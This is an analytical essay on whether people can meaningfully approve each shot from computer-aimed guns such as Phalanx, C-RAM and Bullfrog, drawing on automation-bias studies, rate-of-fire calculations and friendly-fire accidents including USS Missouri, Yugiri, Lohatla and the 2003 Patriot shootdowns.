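An operator with plenty of time may still adopt the machine's opinion. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial images in quick succession, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then returned without its symbol, and participants had to remember the missing symbol. A robot gave its own answer, and participants could change theirs before deciding whether to fire a simulated missile.

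The robot's answers were random, but the participants didn't know that. When it disagreed, they changed their identification 58.3% of the time in the laboratory and 67.3% of the time online. When it agreed, they almost never changed it. Their initial answers were right 72.1% of the time in the laboratory, but after the robot disagreed, only 53.8% of their final answers were right. Online, accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is worse than chance. This happened because the participants were usually right at first, so the robot was usually wrong when it disagreed.

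These experiments measure the quality of people's judgement, not its speed. Participants could look at the unmarked image for as long as they wanted, so time pressure wasn't why they deferred. The robot had also told them it could make mistakes.

However, the task was deliberately hard, and the participants were only about 55% confident in their first answers. Accepting a second opinion is fairly reasonable if you barely remember what you saw, and nothing in the task revealed that the robot's opinion was worthless. Participants who kept their answers when the robot disagreed had been more confident to begin with. The participants weren't selected for military experience, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task doesn't resemble real military target identification. The result probably applies best to an operator looking at a blurred shape that software has labelled "hostile", and least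 to one who can plainly see an attack drone.

People seem to resist machines more on moral questions. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decision-making, participants often questioned a robot adviser's grasp of ethics, and none reported following it blindly. This is somewhat reassuring, but it relies on participants' own accounts of their reasons. Approving a round also mostly involves judging what the target is and who is near it, which is closer to Holbrook's task than to a moral dilemma.

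Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the machine's recommendation, or showing it only on request. Either change could make approval more meaningful, but both take time. An operator might need several seconds to study an unlabelled picture, so they could approve each target this way but hardly every round.

In *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* (2022), the philosopher Jovana Davidovic describes a less visible way in which approval can become a formality. She argues that developers test a weapon together with its operators and change whatever produces wrong answers. Suppose testers keep rejecting correct targets that stand next to something resembling a school bus. The developers remove the confusing object from the display, and the testers then accept the software's judgement. Test accuracy improves, but the operator can no longer see details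 that might have justified a refusal.

### Does the tempo of combat rule people out?

Some military writers think the speed of war will rule out human approval of every shot, whatever people prefer. Adams (2001), in *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking*, argues that weapons are becoming too fast, too small and too numerous for people to direct, in surroundings too complex to follow. Sensors also produce more data than anyone can absorb. People may stay formally in charge, but their real decisions come earlier, when they choose whether to use the system at all. Competition adds pressure, since an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. The Marine Corps University article *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* discusses an extreme version called "hyperwar", in which people might make almost no decisions during the fighting.

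The argument is convincing for missile defence. A missile flying at 300 metres per second crosses Phalanx's effective range of 1,490 metres in about five seconds. An operator who needs 0.56 seconds per round could approve about nine rounds in that time, while the gun could fire about 370. In the US Navy article *Close-in Weapons Systems*, Kunstmann (2025) describes such weapons as built for automated responses that "exceed human reaction times". Davidovic adds that if a weapon works better without a person in the loop, keeping a person there for safety is hard to defend.

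The argument is much weaker as a forecast for all guns. Herr (2015), in *Will Humans Matter in the Wars of 2030?*, calls reports of human obsolescence exaggerated, and recalls that analysts in the 1960s also expected human performance to matter much less. Planners in that decade wrongly expected missiles to replace the dogfight, so the early F-4 Phantom fighter had no built-in cannon. The US Air Force added one after experience in Vietnam.

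People who make this argument also tend to confuse the rate of fire with the tempo of combat, which is how quickly targets appear and become dangerous. A gun that fires 75 rounds a second may guard a gate that people approach on foot. Someone walking takes more than three minutes to cover 300 metres, which gives an operator time to look carefully, call a colleague and broadcast a warning.

When events move too fast for careful thought, people can do some of it beforehand. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argues that practice can speed up gut reactions to a point, but not careful deliberation. Devitt's proposal is modelled on advance directives, in which patients set out how they should be treated if they can no longer decide. Commanders would work through a fast weapon's decisions in a slowed-down simulation, then record what they authorise it to do and accept responsibility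 for it. However, they would be judging a kind of situation, and nobody would approve individual rounds.

### Slowing the gun

Designers can make an automatic gun fire single shots, or short bursts with pauses between them. The rifles Biggs and colleagues used fired one round per trigger pull when set to "semi" and 700 to 950 rounds a minute when set to "auto". The Ukrainian turret Predator already fires one to four rounds at a time.

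How much human approval slows the rate of fire depends on how many rounds each approval covers. In the table below, the operator starts deciding as soon as a burst ends and always takes 0.56 seconds, which is optimistic.

| Each approval covers | M240 (850 a minute) | Phalanx (4,500 a minute) |
|---|---|---|
| One round | about 110 a minute | about 110 a minute |
| Five rounds | about 360 a minute | about 490 a minute |
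| Twenty rounds | about 630 a minute | about 1,480 a minute |

If a person must approve every round, the Phalanx and the M240 fire at the same speed, because the person sets the pace. The Phalanx would then fire little faster than an ordinary rifle. If each approval covers five rounds, the M240 keeps more than 40% of its rate of fire.

That loss may matter less than it seems, because machine gunners don't fire continuously. For sustained fire with the M240, the US Army trains gunners to fire bursts of six to nine rounds with four or five seconds between them, about 100 rounds a minute, to keep the barrel from overheating. Those pauses are long enough for a person to make a deliberate decision about the next burst. A computer can also use them to correct the aim.

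Slower fire is a disadvantage when the target is dangerous and moves fast. The hypothetical gun from earlier has perfect aim and a scatter of 1 milliradian. If a small drone 15 centimetres in radius flies straight at it at 30 metres per second, an operator who approves a round every 0.56 seconds can fire 18 rounds while the drone closes from 500 metres to about 215. The chance that at least one round hits is about 85%, partly because each round is more likely to hit as the range shrinks.

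If the drone flies at 150 metres per second, closer to the speed of a jet-powered drone, the operator can approve only four rounds before it is 250 metres away, which gives about a one in three chance of a hit. Firing freely at 850 rounds a minute over the same distance, the gun releases about 24 rounds and has about an 88% chance of a hit. Several slow drones arriving together would cause a similar problem, because the operator would have to divide the approvals among them.

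Slowing the gun is a viable option against a single slow drone, a vehicle or a person on foot, but a poor one against a missile. The safety of the people the gun protects also matters. If a slower gun lets a drone reach a barracks or a block of flats, people may die because of the pause that gave the operator more control.

### A soldier's trigger pull authorises a burst

Armies have never required human gunners to authorise each shot separately. Since the first machine guns, one pull of the trigger has authorised a run of rounds. A soldier who takes half a second to stop firing an M240 releases about seven rounds too many, yet nobody concludes that the soldier lacks control of the gun. The law regulates attacks rather than individual rounds, and Article 36 originally proposed human control over individual attacks. Requiring approval of each round only when a computer aims would hold a computer-aimed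 gun to a much stricter standard than a soldier's, even if it fired shorter, more accurate bursts.

This seems a decisive objection to requiring per-shot authorisation as a general rule. But a command to a computer isn't always equivalent to a soldier's trigger pull, because the soldier does two things that may not happen when a computer aims the gun.

A soldier has to keep holding the trigger for the gun to go on firing. If an operator instead clicks once and software sets the length of the burst, the gun fires for that long unless somebody intervenes. This difference is easy to remove by making the operator hold down a switch, so that the gun stops if the operator lets go, faints or loses the link. Holding a switch won't make anyone react faster, but it makes a distracted operator more likely to stop the gun than to leave it running.

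The soldier also aims the gun throughout a burst, so the barrel swings to somebody else only if the soldier moves it. Software can swing the barrel to another target in a fraction of a second, without a new command. The comparison with a trigger pull therefore works only when a person has selected the target and the software cannot switch to another. Otherwise, an operator might approve a burst at a drone and find that the last ten rounds went towards a second object that nobody had looked at.

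### Where approval of each shot is real, and where it is formal

Per-shot approval works when the threat is slow, the gun fires single rounds, and something important could change between rounds. A deliberate shot at a person is the clearest case. The target may fall, drop the weapon or raise both hands, or a bystander may step into view. Each is a reason to withhold the next round, and an operator with a clear picture can notice it within a second or two. The SMASH rifle sight already comes close to this arrangement because it releases a single round, and only while the shooter holds the trigger.

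When the target is a small drone over an empty field, an operator can often approve each shot, but doing so adds little. Once the operator has correctly identified the drone, the decision to fire the tenth round is usually the same as the decision to fire the first. That changes mainly if the drone crosses in front of a house or a friendly aircraft, and the operator could deal with that by stopping the burst or by blocking fire in that direction in advance.

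An operator could not meaningfully approve each Phalanx round fired at a missile. The operator might press a key when prompted, but at 13 milliseconds per round the gun would have to fire before the operator answered. Approval can be just as empty when there is plenty of time, as in Asaro's example of the light and the button, so we can't tell from the rate of fire whether an operator's approval is meaningful. A better test would be to include friendly drones and unarmed people in realistic exercises, have the software mislabel some of them as targets, and count how often operators refuse to fire.

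## How do guns in service divide the decision, and what have accidents shown?

Crews of computer-aimed guns usually approve a firing mode or an engagement rather than individual rounds. In the best-documented accidents, a weapon fired because of a wrong identification, an early order or a broken part. Requiring a person to approve every shot would probably have prevented few of these accidents. Limits on where a gun can point and how long it can fire would have helped in some.

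### Who decides in four kinds of gun

| Gun | What the person does | What that covers | Time to decide | How the person stops it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx at sea, manual mode | Orders fire at a tracked target | One engagement | About 3 to 18 seconds | Withdraws the order |
| Phalanx at sea, automatic mode | Switches the mode on and watches | Every object that fits the criteria | As long as needed beforehand, then seconds | Orders the gun to hold fire, or leaves the mode |
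| Phalanx on land | Watches the airspace, and may approve the fire | One incoming shell or a volley | About 10 seconds | Withholds fire |
| Sentry guns in South Korea and Israel | Identifies a person and orders fire | Fire at that person | Often minutes | Stops firing by remote control |
| Bullfrog | Approves a target that software presents | One engagement | About 5 to 23 seconds | Public accounts don't specify |

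### Phalanx at sea

Systems such as Phalanx have two main modes, as Bode and Watts explain in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021). In manual mode, an operator authorises the firing and manages the engagement. In automatic mode, the gun searches for, tracks and fires at whatever fits criteria people set beforehand, and the operator can only stop it.

Officials sometimes use the same words for manual and automatic modes. In 2014 a British minister, Lord Astor, told Parliament that a human has to authorise weapons release even with Phalanx. That means approving a target in manual mode, but in automatic mode it can only mean switching the mode on, which may cover several missiles that nobody has detected yet.

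Under automatic control, a 1988 version of the Phalanx ranks the first six threats it detects at about 9,100 metres and engages them at about 3,600 metres, according to NavWeaps. A missile flying at 300 metres per second takes 18 seconds to travel between those two points. Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS* puts the speed of supersonic missiles at half a mile to a mile per second, which leaves three to seven seconds. In 18 seconds, an operator could check whether a friendly aircraft is due from that direction, but in three the operator could do little more than let the gun fire or stop it.

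The main human decision about automatic mode is therefore whether to use it. A captain has good reason to switch it on when expecting missiles in open water and to switch it off when the ship's own helicopter is returning. Newer versions have a day-and-night camera, so an operator in manual mode can look at a small boat or a helicopter before firing.

### Phalanx on land

The US Army's land version, known as C-RAM or Centurion, protects bases from rockets and mortar shells. Radars detect an incoming shell, a computer predicts its path, and alarms warn people to take cover while the gun receives aiming data.

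The sources are less clear about who approves firing. NavWeaps writes that C-RAM itself "authorizes" the gun to shoot, and Defense Industry Daily mentions no soldier at that step. Someone can probably withhold fire, since helicopters use the same airspace.

There is time for one decision but not many. Suppose a mortar shell stays in the air for 25 seconds and the radars need five seconds to work out its path. The gun's shells take almost four seconds to reach 2,000 metres, and they should hit the mortar shell several seconds before it lands. That leaves roughly ten seconds for everything else, including the decision.

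Hardly anything else flies like a mortar shell, so the operator has little to identify. It is more useful for the operator to check what else is in the sky and where the gun's rounds may land.

According to NavWeaps, C-RAM also sends out a drone with laser-guided munitions to kill whoever fired the mortar. This is a much harder decision than shooting down the shell, because the mortar crew may have left or may be standing among civilians. The operator also has more time to find out, so approval to shoot down the shell shouldn't cover the attack on the crew.

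### Sentry guns in South Korea and Israel

Sentry guns watch a border or a fence and are meant for use against people. Samsung Techwin made South Korea's best-known model, the SGR-A1. The company said the gun needed a soldier's approval to fire, but press accounts have long differed on whether it did.

Another South Korean company, DoDAAM, makes the Super aEgis II, which carries a heavy machine gun. Its engineers told the BBC in 2015 that the original version could fire automatically, but that customers had asked for safeguards because they feared a mistake. An operator now enters a password to unlock the gun and then gives a separate command to fire, and only that command concerns a target.

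Israel has mounted remotely controlled machine guns in small towers along the Gaza fence. Sensors alert soldiers in a control room, who look through the gun's camera, ask a commander for permission and fire with a joystick. The soldier has much the same role as an ordinary gunner, but a narrower view.

People usually approach these guns on foot, so an operator usually has time to decide, and there is little reason to let software give the order to fire. But the safeguards depend on software settings and procedure. The Super aEgis II used to have a mode that fired without human approval, and an owner could restore it mostly by changing the software.

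### Bullfrog

Bullfrog's software finds, identifies and tracks a target, then presents it to an operator. Eric B reports in *Marine Corps Pairs Autonomous M240 Turret w/ Expeditionary Air Defense* that the operator authorises every engagement. TechSpot writes that a person approves "each shot", but "engagement" is almost certainly the right word, because no one could approve each round at 850 rounds a minute. One approval may then cover a single burst or several at the same drone.

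Eric B also lists an autonomous and a semi-autonomous mode. If the operator approves every target, both modes are semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definitions, and "autonomous" means only that the software does the searching and tracking. Alternatively, the gun may be able to fire without approval, and its users have agreed not to let it. The maker could settle this by saying whether the gun itself prevents firing without approval or only a rule for crews does.

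The time available depends on the drone's speed. Eric B gives a detection range of up to 1,500 metres, and TechSpot gives an effective firing range of 800 metres. A drone flying at 30 metres per second takes 23 seconds to cover the 700 metres in between, while one flying at 150 metres per second takes less than five.

TechSpot objects that the final button press means little when software has selected, tracked and recommended the target. This seems too strong when the operator has 20 seconds and a clear picture, but it is fair when the operator sees a box around a few grey pixels and has several more boxes to check.

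The same mount can carry an M134 minigun, which typically fires 50 or more rounds a second. Approving a half-second burst releases seven rounds from the M240 but would release at least 25 from the minigun. An operator who switches from the M240 to the minigun needs to know that the same button now authorizes much more fire.

### Has practice lowered the standard of control?

Bode and Watts argue that decades of using air defence systems have changed what states accept as human control. They drew on manufacturers' brochures, defence ministries, think tanks and the press to catalogue 28 such systems, which at least 60 states have operated. They recorded what each system does, how upgrades changed it and, where they could find figures, how fast it responds and how many targets it can handle at once. They also examined cases in which such systems shot down three airliners and two friendly jets.

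Several of the short-range systems can go from detecting a target to engaging it in about six seconds. At that speed, a required approval can shrink to a brief chance to veto. Bode and Watts found that many small upgrades had moved operators from controlling the weapon to supervising it. Operators are left with roles that are "minimal but impossibly complex". They have little to do for long periods, then a few seconds to judge whether a machine they only partly understand is wrong.

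States kept buying and using these systems, and Bode and Watts argue that states came to treat this reduced role as appropriate without debating it. Bode and Watts call this an emerging norm and argue that it undercuts attempts to write a stricter standard into law.

The catalogue is better evidence of the machines' capabilities than of how crews use them. Bode and Watts acknowledge that many capabilities are secret, that manufacturers may exaggerate, and that they don't know the rules crews follow. A system may have an automatic mode that its owner rarely uses. A six-second response time covers only the machine's reaction, and a crew may already have been watching the same aircraft for minutes.

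Only seven of the 28 systems include guns, and all the shootdowns that Bode and Watts examine involved missiles. They chose cases that went wrong, so their cases show how control can fail but not how often it does.

The comparison with the past is the weakest part of Bode and Watts's argument. They hold that gunners in the Second World War, who tracked aircraft by hand, kept meaningful control. But in July 1943, Allied gunners around Sicily, who aimed and fired their guns themselves, shot down 23 American transport planes during a parachute operation.

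Horowitz and Scharre draw nearly the opposite lesson, writing that supervised defensive systems have been in use for decades "without raising significant questions about their legality or appropriateness". They count setting the rules, activating the system and supervising it as human control, so in their view a definition that ruled out such systems would be impractical, and states would be unlikely to adopt it.

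In 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, wrote that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome missile system seem to stay within meaningful human control. It reasoned that they work within tight limits, target munitions rather than people, and let an operator override them.

A lack of controversy doesn't prove that operators could catch a mistake, because mistakes may have been rare or have killed few people. But Horowitz and Scharre are right that much of the control over a fast weapon comes before it fires. The main question is whether that is enough, or whether somebody must also be able to judge each target. Control before firing seems adequate for a gun that defends a ship in an empty sea, where few things resemble a missile, but it is much less adequate when friendly ships and aircraft are nearby.

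### The Phalanx burst that hit USS Missouri, 1991

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, rounds from a Phalanx gun on the frigate USS Jarrett hit the battleship USS Missouri. Iraqi forces had fired an anti-ship missile from the shore, and a British ship shot it down. During the attack, the Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting material that draws missiles away from a ship. The Jarrett was two to three miles away with its gun in automatic mode.

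The US Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents* states that the gun "malfunctioned and fired a quick burst at the chaff". The Missouri's former executive officer estimated that four rounds hit the ship. Most had lost so much speed that they bounced off, but one went through a guest berth. Nobody was hurt.

The department was investigating exposure to depleted uranium, not the gun, and didn't identify a fault. The gun may have worked as designed, because chaff is meant to attract radar-guided weapons. But chaff slows down almost at once and then drifts, so a gun built to shoot at fast missiles should not have targeted it.

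The crew had decided only to put the gun in automatic mode, and nobody ordered this burst. An operator who had to approve the target might have refused, if they could tell chaff from a missile within seconds during an attack. Approving each later round would have added little, because the target was already wrong before the first round was fired.

### The American jet that Yugiri shot down, 1996

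On 4 June 1996, the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American A-6E Intruder during an exercise in the Pacific. The jet was towing a practice target for the ship's Phalanx. Both crew members ejected, and a boat from Yugiri rescued them.

Japan's official investigation into its downing of a U.S. Navy plane blamed human error. The gunnery officer ordered fire before anyone had contacted the aircraft to confirm its position, and the captain failed to notice the mistake, according to the investigation's findings in The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996). A Japanese navy official had first suggested a mechanical problem, the newspaper reported in *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996).

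How early the order came depends partly on the length of the tow cable, which is disputed. According to TWZ's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*, American officials said the target was about 2.5 miles behind the jet, while a Japanese official said the cable was only 100 metres long. At the jet's speed of 340 knots, the target would have been about 23 seconds behind it by the American figure, but little more than half a second by the Japanese one. If the cable was that short, even a slightly early order could have been disastrous.

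In this accident, the gun hit the wrong target on a human order. Requiring approval of each shot would not have corrected the gunnery officer's belief that it was safe to fire, but it would have slowed the gun. The Phalanx fired 50 rounds a second, and the jet's engines quickly caught fire. A single unguided round would probably have missed and given everyone a moment to notice the mistake. Keeping the gun locked until the pilot had reported clear would have been a more direct remedy.

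### The Lohatla gun, 2007

On 12 October 2007, a twin-barrelled 35-millimetre anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers and injured 15 at Lohatla, a South African army training centre. Eight guns stood in a row, 20 metres apart, for a live-fire exercise against targets on the ground. The gun on the far right jammed, and technicians repaired it. When its crew resumed firing, it swung all the way to the left and fired along the row.

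The defence minister, Lekota (2007), in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*, told parliament that the guns at Lohatla were in manual mode, though people sometimes cite the accident as a case of a robotic gun that went out of control. In manual mode, the crew aims the gun and clamps it in position. The crews were therefore firing without the protection of electric mode, in which a computer keeps the barrel within boundaries that people set in advance.

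The army's board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure. Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, reports that a connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun had broken. Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. A pin had failed on a similar gun in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa. The board recommended a redesign.

The software was suspected at first. The engineer Richard Young told ITWeb that he had seen a gun go out of control several times in earlier trials. Testers had put up two steel poles with a rope between them to stop it swinging, and the gun eventually knocked the poles down. After the inquiry, ITWeb reported that the board and the police had ruled out human negligence and software as causes.

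Published accounts of the burst are inconsistent. Lekota said that one barrel fired 15 to 20 rounds in under a second, while Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) gives one-eighth of a second. A barrel of this type normally fires about nine rounds a second, so 15 to 20 rounds would take around two seconds. A very alert gunner might have cut a two-second burst short, but the soldiers in the next position had almost no chance to get out of the way.

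Nobody chose the wrong target at Lohatla, and the crew had permission to fire at the intended ones. Firing one round per command would probably have saved lives, because the gunner would have had to give another command for the gun to fire again while it pointed at fellow soldiers. A very short automatic limit on each burst would have achieved much the same, since the benefit would have come from the pause rather than from better judgement about the target.

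### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot, an American air defence system, fires guided missiles, so its crew can realistically approve each launch. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado in March and an American F-18 on 2 April, killing three aircrew. Bode and Watts count these as two of the system's 11 engagements. Between the two incidents, a Patriot battery locked onto an American F-16, whose pilot attacked the battery.

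The British inquiry into the Tornado, which Bode and Watts quote, found that Patriot had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Patriot's criteria covered such missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado also failed to answer an electronic signal that prompts aircraft to identify themselves. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they launched a missile.

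The crew had a minute to say no, which was plenty of time, but they had little reason to. Their training taught them to react quickly and trust the system. The Army knew that the system's classifications were sometimes wrong, and training exercises had repeatedly exposed problems with the identification signal, but nobody had made these weaknesses clear to the operators.

The F-18 case involved less human choice. In Scharre's account, the missile crew responded to a false missile track by bringing the launchers to "ready" while the system was in automatic mode, and the system fired without a further order. A separate approval step might have helped, but the missile crew in the Tornado case had one and still launched.

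### John Hawley on supervising automation

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for many years, traces the failures to the operators' job, which automation had changed from controlling the system to monitoring it. Operators usually had too little to do to stay alert, and in a crisis they had to evaluate a decision process they no longer knew well.

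The Army made the problem worse when, confident in the automatic mode after the 1991 Gulf War, it cut operators' training and assigned less experienced crews. Hawley and colleagues argue that a system like Patriot needs more human expertise, because its operators have to know when to doubt it. Hawley thinks it is unreasonable to expect people to supervise such a complex system reliably. A legal requirement for a human decision may put no more than what Hawley calls "a warm body" at the control station.

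After the shootdowns, the Army required crews to get permission from an Air Force authority before each engagement. Hawley writes that this "took Patriot out of the fight", because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for crews to ask. The rule made crews less likely to shoot down a friendly jet but left the people Patriot was protecting more exposed.

Crews can also err by trusting a machine too little. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

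Such accidents still happen when people give the order to fire. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that the Navy's investigation found the incident entirely avoidable and blamed miscommunication, rushed training and failed equipment.

| Accident | Wrong target | Human order to fire | Mechanical fault | Failure to stop | Would approving each shot have helped? |
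|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USS Missouri, 1991 | Yes, chaff | No, only the choice of automatic mode | Alleged, but never identified | Little time, as the burst was short | Perhaps, if the operator had recognised the chaff |
| Yugiri, 1996 | Yes, the towing aircraft | Yes, too early | None found | Secondary to the early order | Mainly by slowing the gun |
| Lohatla, 2007 | No, the gun left its target | Yes, at the intended targets | Yes, a broken connection | Yes, within about two seconds | Probably, by limiting the burst |
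| Patriot, Tornado, 2003 | Yes, a wrong classification | Yes | Jet's identification signal went unanswered | Not the main problem | No, the crew approved the launch |
| Patriot, F-18, 2003 | Yes, a false missile track | Only to make the launchers ready | None central to the accident | Little chance after launch | Perhaps, if the crew had doubted the track |

### The runaway gun

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who has written widely on autonomous weapons, compares a failing autonomous weapon to a runaway gun, a machine gun that keeps firing after the gunner lets go of the trigger. This can happen with an M240 if a worn part no longer catches the bolt. Each shot powers the next, so the gun keeps firing until it runs out of ammunition or someone breaks the belt. Until then, the gunner has to keep it pointed in a safe direction.

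One mistake with an automatic gun can cause a very long burst. At its fastest rate, Phalanx takes about 21 seconds to empty its magazine.

An autonomous gun can also repeat a mistake on new targets. If its software mistakes friendly drones for enemy ones, it may shoot at every friendly drone in range. A full Phalanx magazine holds enough rounds to fire 100 at each of 15 drones. Other guns with the same software may make the same mistake on the same day, whereas confused human gunners tend to make different mistakes. The two Patriot shootdowns and the near miss took place within about two weeks, and misclassification was a major factor in both shootdowns.

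A supervisor who notices the problem can stop the gun only if the stop command works separately from whatever failed. Letting go of the trigger does not stop an M240 whose bolt no longer catches. Phalanx is easier to stop in this respect because cutting the outside power that turns its barrels ends the burst. A computer-aimed M240 would need a device that blocks or cuts the ammunition belt.

### Limits that don't depend on a quick reaction

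Designers can restrict where a gun points. NavWeaps reports that the Phalanx mount turns about 150 degrees to either side, which leaves a 60-degree sector it can't face. A gun can also have a switch that cuts the firing circuit whenever the barrel points in a forbidden direction. This matters because the Phalanx turns at up to about 115 degrees per second, so it could swing from the open sea to a neighbouring ship in roughly a second.

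Such a switch would probably have prevented the deaths at Lohatla if it had measured the barrel's actual direction and had not relied on the broken connection. A solid stop could also have worked, but it would have had to withstand the momentum of a heavy gun, as the fallen poles in Young's story suggest.

Burst limits cap the damage from any single command. Early Phalanx guns could fire continuously or in bursts of 60 or 100 rounds. At 3,000 rounds a minute, 60 rounds take 1.2 seconds, so an operator could sometimes stop the gun before the limit did. An older American naval gun with the same kind of rotating barrels also offered ten-round bursts, which last a fifth of a second, less than most people's reaction time. A limit that low limits the harm to bystanders even when the operator notices nothing.

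Later Phalanx versions match the length of the burst to the type of target. This saves ammunition, but it is a weaker safeguard than a fixed limit, because a computer that misidentifies the target may also set the wrong burst length. A separate counter that cuts off the gun after a fixed number of rounds avoids this problem. Loading fewer rounds is an even cruder limit, but it is almost impossible for software to override.

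Self-destructing ammunition limits how far stray rounds can fly. The Jarrett's rounds flew at least three kilometres before they hit the Missouri, about twice the gun's effective range. Rounds that self-destructed at two kilometres would not have reached the battleship. Navies have used solid rounds instead because solid rounds penetrate missiles better.

Every such limit adds risk, because a missile may come from the blocked direction or survive the short burst. Fixed limits also do little when the right and wrong targets are close together. The jet was towing Yugiri's practice target on a 100-metre cable, so the two were in almost the same direction and at almost the same distance. No firing arc could have separated them, and the only reliable safeguard was for the crew to wait for the pilot's confirmation.

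## If not each shot, what should a person authorise?

A person can reasonably authorise fire at a whole group of drones or missiles, or switch the gun on against them for a limited time in a limited area. When the targets are people on a street, a person should choose each target and approve each short burst, because the operator's information can go out of date faster. A gunman can surrender within two seconds, whereas an attack drone heading for a depot will still be an attack drone twenty seconds later.

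### Four sizes of approval

One approval can cover a burst, an engagement, an attack, or everything the gun does while it is on. When an approval covers more, the person decides less often but has to predict more.

| One approval covers | What the person must know | How often they decide | What can change before the next decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A burst | What the target is, and who is near the line of fire now | Every second or so while the gun is in action | Very little, if the burst is short |
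| An engagement | The same, plus where the target may go before the gun hits it | Once per target | The target surrenders, or crosses in front of a house |
| An attack | Which targets it includes, what they are worth and whom the fire may harm | Once per raid or assault | Targets mix with bystanders, or new objects arrive |
| Activation within set limits | What may enter the area, and how often the software picks wrongly | Once per watch | Weather, traffic, the enemy's tactics and who is nearby |

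If a person authorises each burst, the bursts have to be short. Five rounds from an M240 take about a third of a second, but 100 rounds take seven seconds, long enough for someone to run across the street.

An engagement has no fixed length, because it lasts until the gun hits, loses or abandons the target. The gun could fire continuously at a weaving drone for 20 seconds, using nearly 300 rounds. The software usually also determines whether the target has been lost. If the camera loses a drone behind a tree and picks up a bird on the other side, the approval should lapse, because it covered only the drone.

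*Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, describes control as covering when, where and how people use weapons, and against what or whom. A person who approves a burst decides all of these, but a person who activates a gun for the night decides them only loosely, because the gun may then fire at any time before dawn, anywhere in its set arc, at anything that fits the target description.

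### What counts as one attack?

Roff and Moyes want a person to judge each attack, at the lowest level of command where somebody has to apply the law. This means the people running a particular fight, not the general who planned the campaign. They base this on Article 57, which requires precautions of those who plan or decide upon an attack, and infer that the drafters expected people to take those precautions one attack at a time. On their view, a weapon may not move from one attack to the next unless a person orders it to.

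Roff and Moyes also warn against stretching the word "attack". If an army treats a week of automatic fire across a province as one attack, a single order covers all of it, and the person who gives that order knows almost nothing about the places where the gun will fire. The army could say it follows the law even though nobody has applied the law to any particular target. They want an explicit requirement of human control partly to prevent this.

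However, they accept that one attack can include several uses of force against several objects, and they don't settle how close together the objects must be or how long the attack may last.

In its 2026 position paper on autonomous weapons, the ICRC says that the weapon carries out a separate attack each time it selects and engages a specific person or object, and that each attack begins when a person activates the weapon. The ICRC acknowledges that others disagree, but points to the treaty rules on mines, several of which apply from when soldiers lay the mine, not when somebody steps on it.

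On this view, a gun that shoots at seven drones carries out seven attacks, but a person may judge all seven in one decision beforehand. That person has to ensure that every possible strike would be lawful, whatever triggers it, over the whole area and for as long as the weapon is on.

Combining the ICRC's definition with Roff and Moyes's rule could give a much stricter result. If every engagement is an attack and a person must order each attack separately, an operator must approve every target, and Phalanx's automatic mode would break the rule. But if a raid by seven missiles is one attack, a single order is enough. A rule for guns would therefore work better if it specified the number of targets, the area and the duration instead of relying on the word "attack".

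### Seven drones in thirty seconds

Suppose seven small drones fly towards a depot at 30 metres per second. A turret beside the depot, armed with an M240 machine gun, opens fire when they are 800 metres away, just under 30 seconds before the first drone would arrive. Shooting down each drone takes an average of 20 rounds, fired in four bursts of five.

The firing takes about ten seconds. Swinging to each drone and checking that it has fallen takes perhaps another second per drone, or seven seconds in total. That leaves about 13 seconds for human decisions if the gun waits for each one.

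| One approval covers | Decisions | Time for each |
|---|---|---|
| One round | 140 | 0.09 s |
| A burst of five | 28 | 0.5 s |
| One drone (an engagement) | 7 | 1.9 s |
| All seven drones (one attack, on the broad view) | 1 | 13 s |
| The whole watch (activation) | None during the raid | As long as needed beforehand |

The police officers in the reaction tests took 0.56 seconds to make a simple decision about coloured lights. An operator who approved each round at that pace would stop only two drones in the thirty seconds. An operator who approved each burst would stop six, and the seventh would probably get through. Even then, the operator would exercise little judgement, because half a second is barely enough time to notice that a box on the screen has moved.

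Approving each drone is feasible, and the operator has more time than the table suggests. The operator can study the next drone while the gun fires at the current one, which gives about four seconds for each. If the turret detects the drones at 1,500 metres, the operator has another 23 seconds before the first comes into range, enough to look at all seven for three seconds each.

If the operator approves a target early, the approval is at least twenty seconds old when the gun fires. In twenty seconds, a drone flies 600 metres. It's still the same drone, but there may now be a road or a helicopter behind it. So the operator can identify the target early, but someone or something has to check the line of fire at the last moment. A computer can do part of this check by preventing the gun from firing in blocked directions.

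Approving all seven targets at once gives the operator 13 seconds to look at the whole raid, and probably a better sense of it than seven hurried glances would. But one mistaken approval can then affect more targets. If the software identifies each target correctly 99% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, there is about a 7% chance that at least one of the seven isn't an enemy drone.

### How much awareness and time does a decision need?

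Hardly any of these approvals would meet the standard that the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) set in 2014, which requires full awareness, time to deliberate and a means to abort. Nobody can judge in 1.9 seconds whether an attack is necessary and what accidental harm it may cause. Thirteen seconds for the whole group is more plausible, though still tight.

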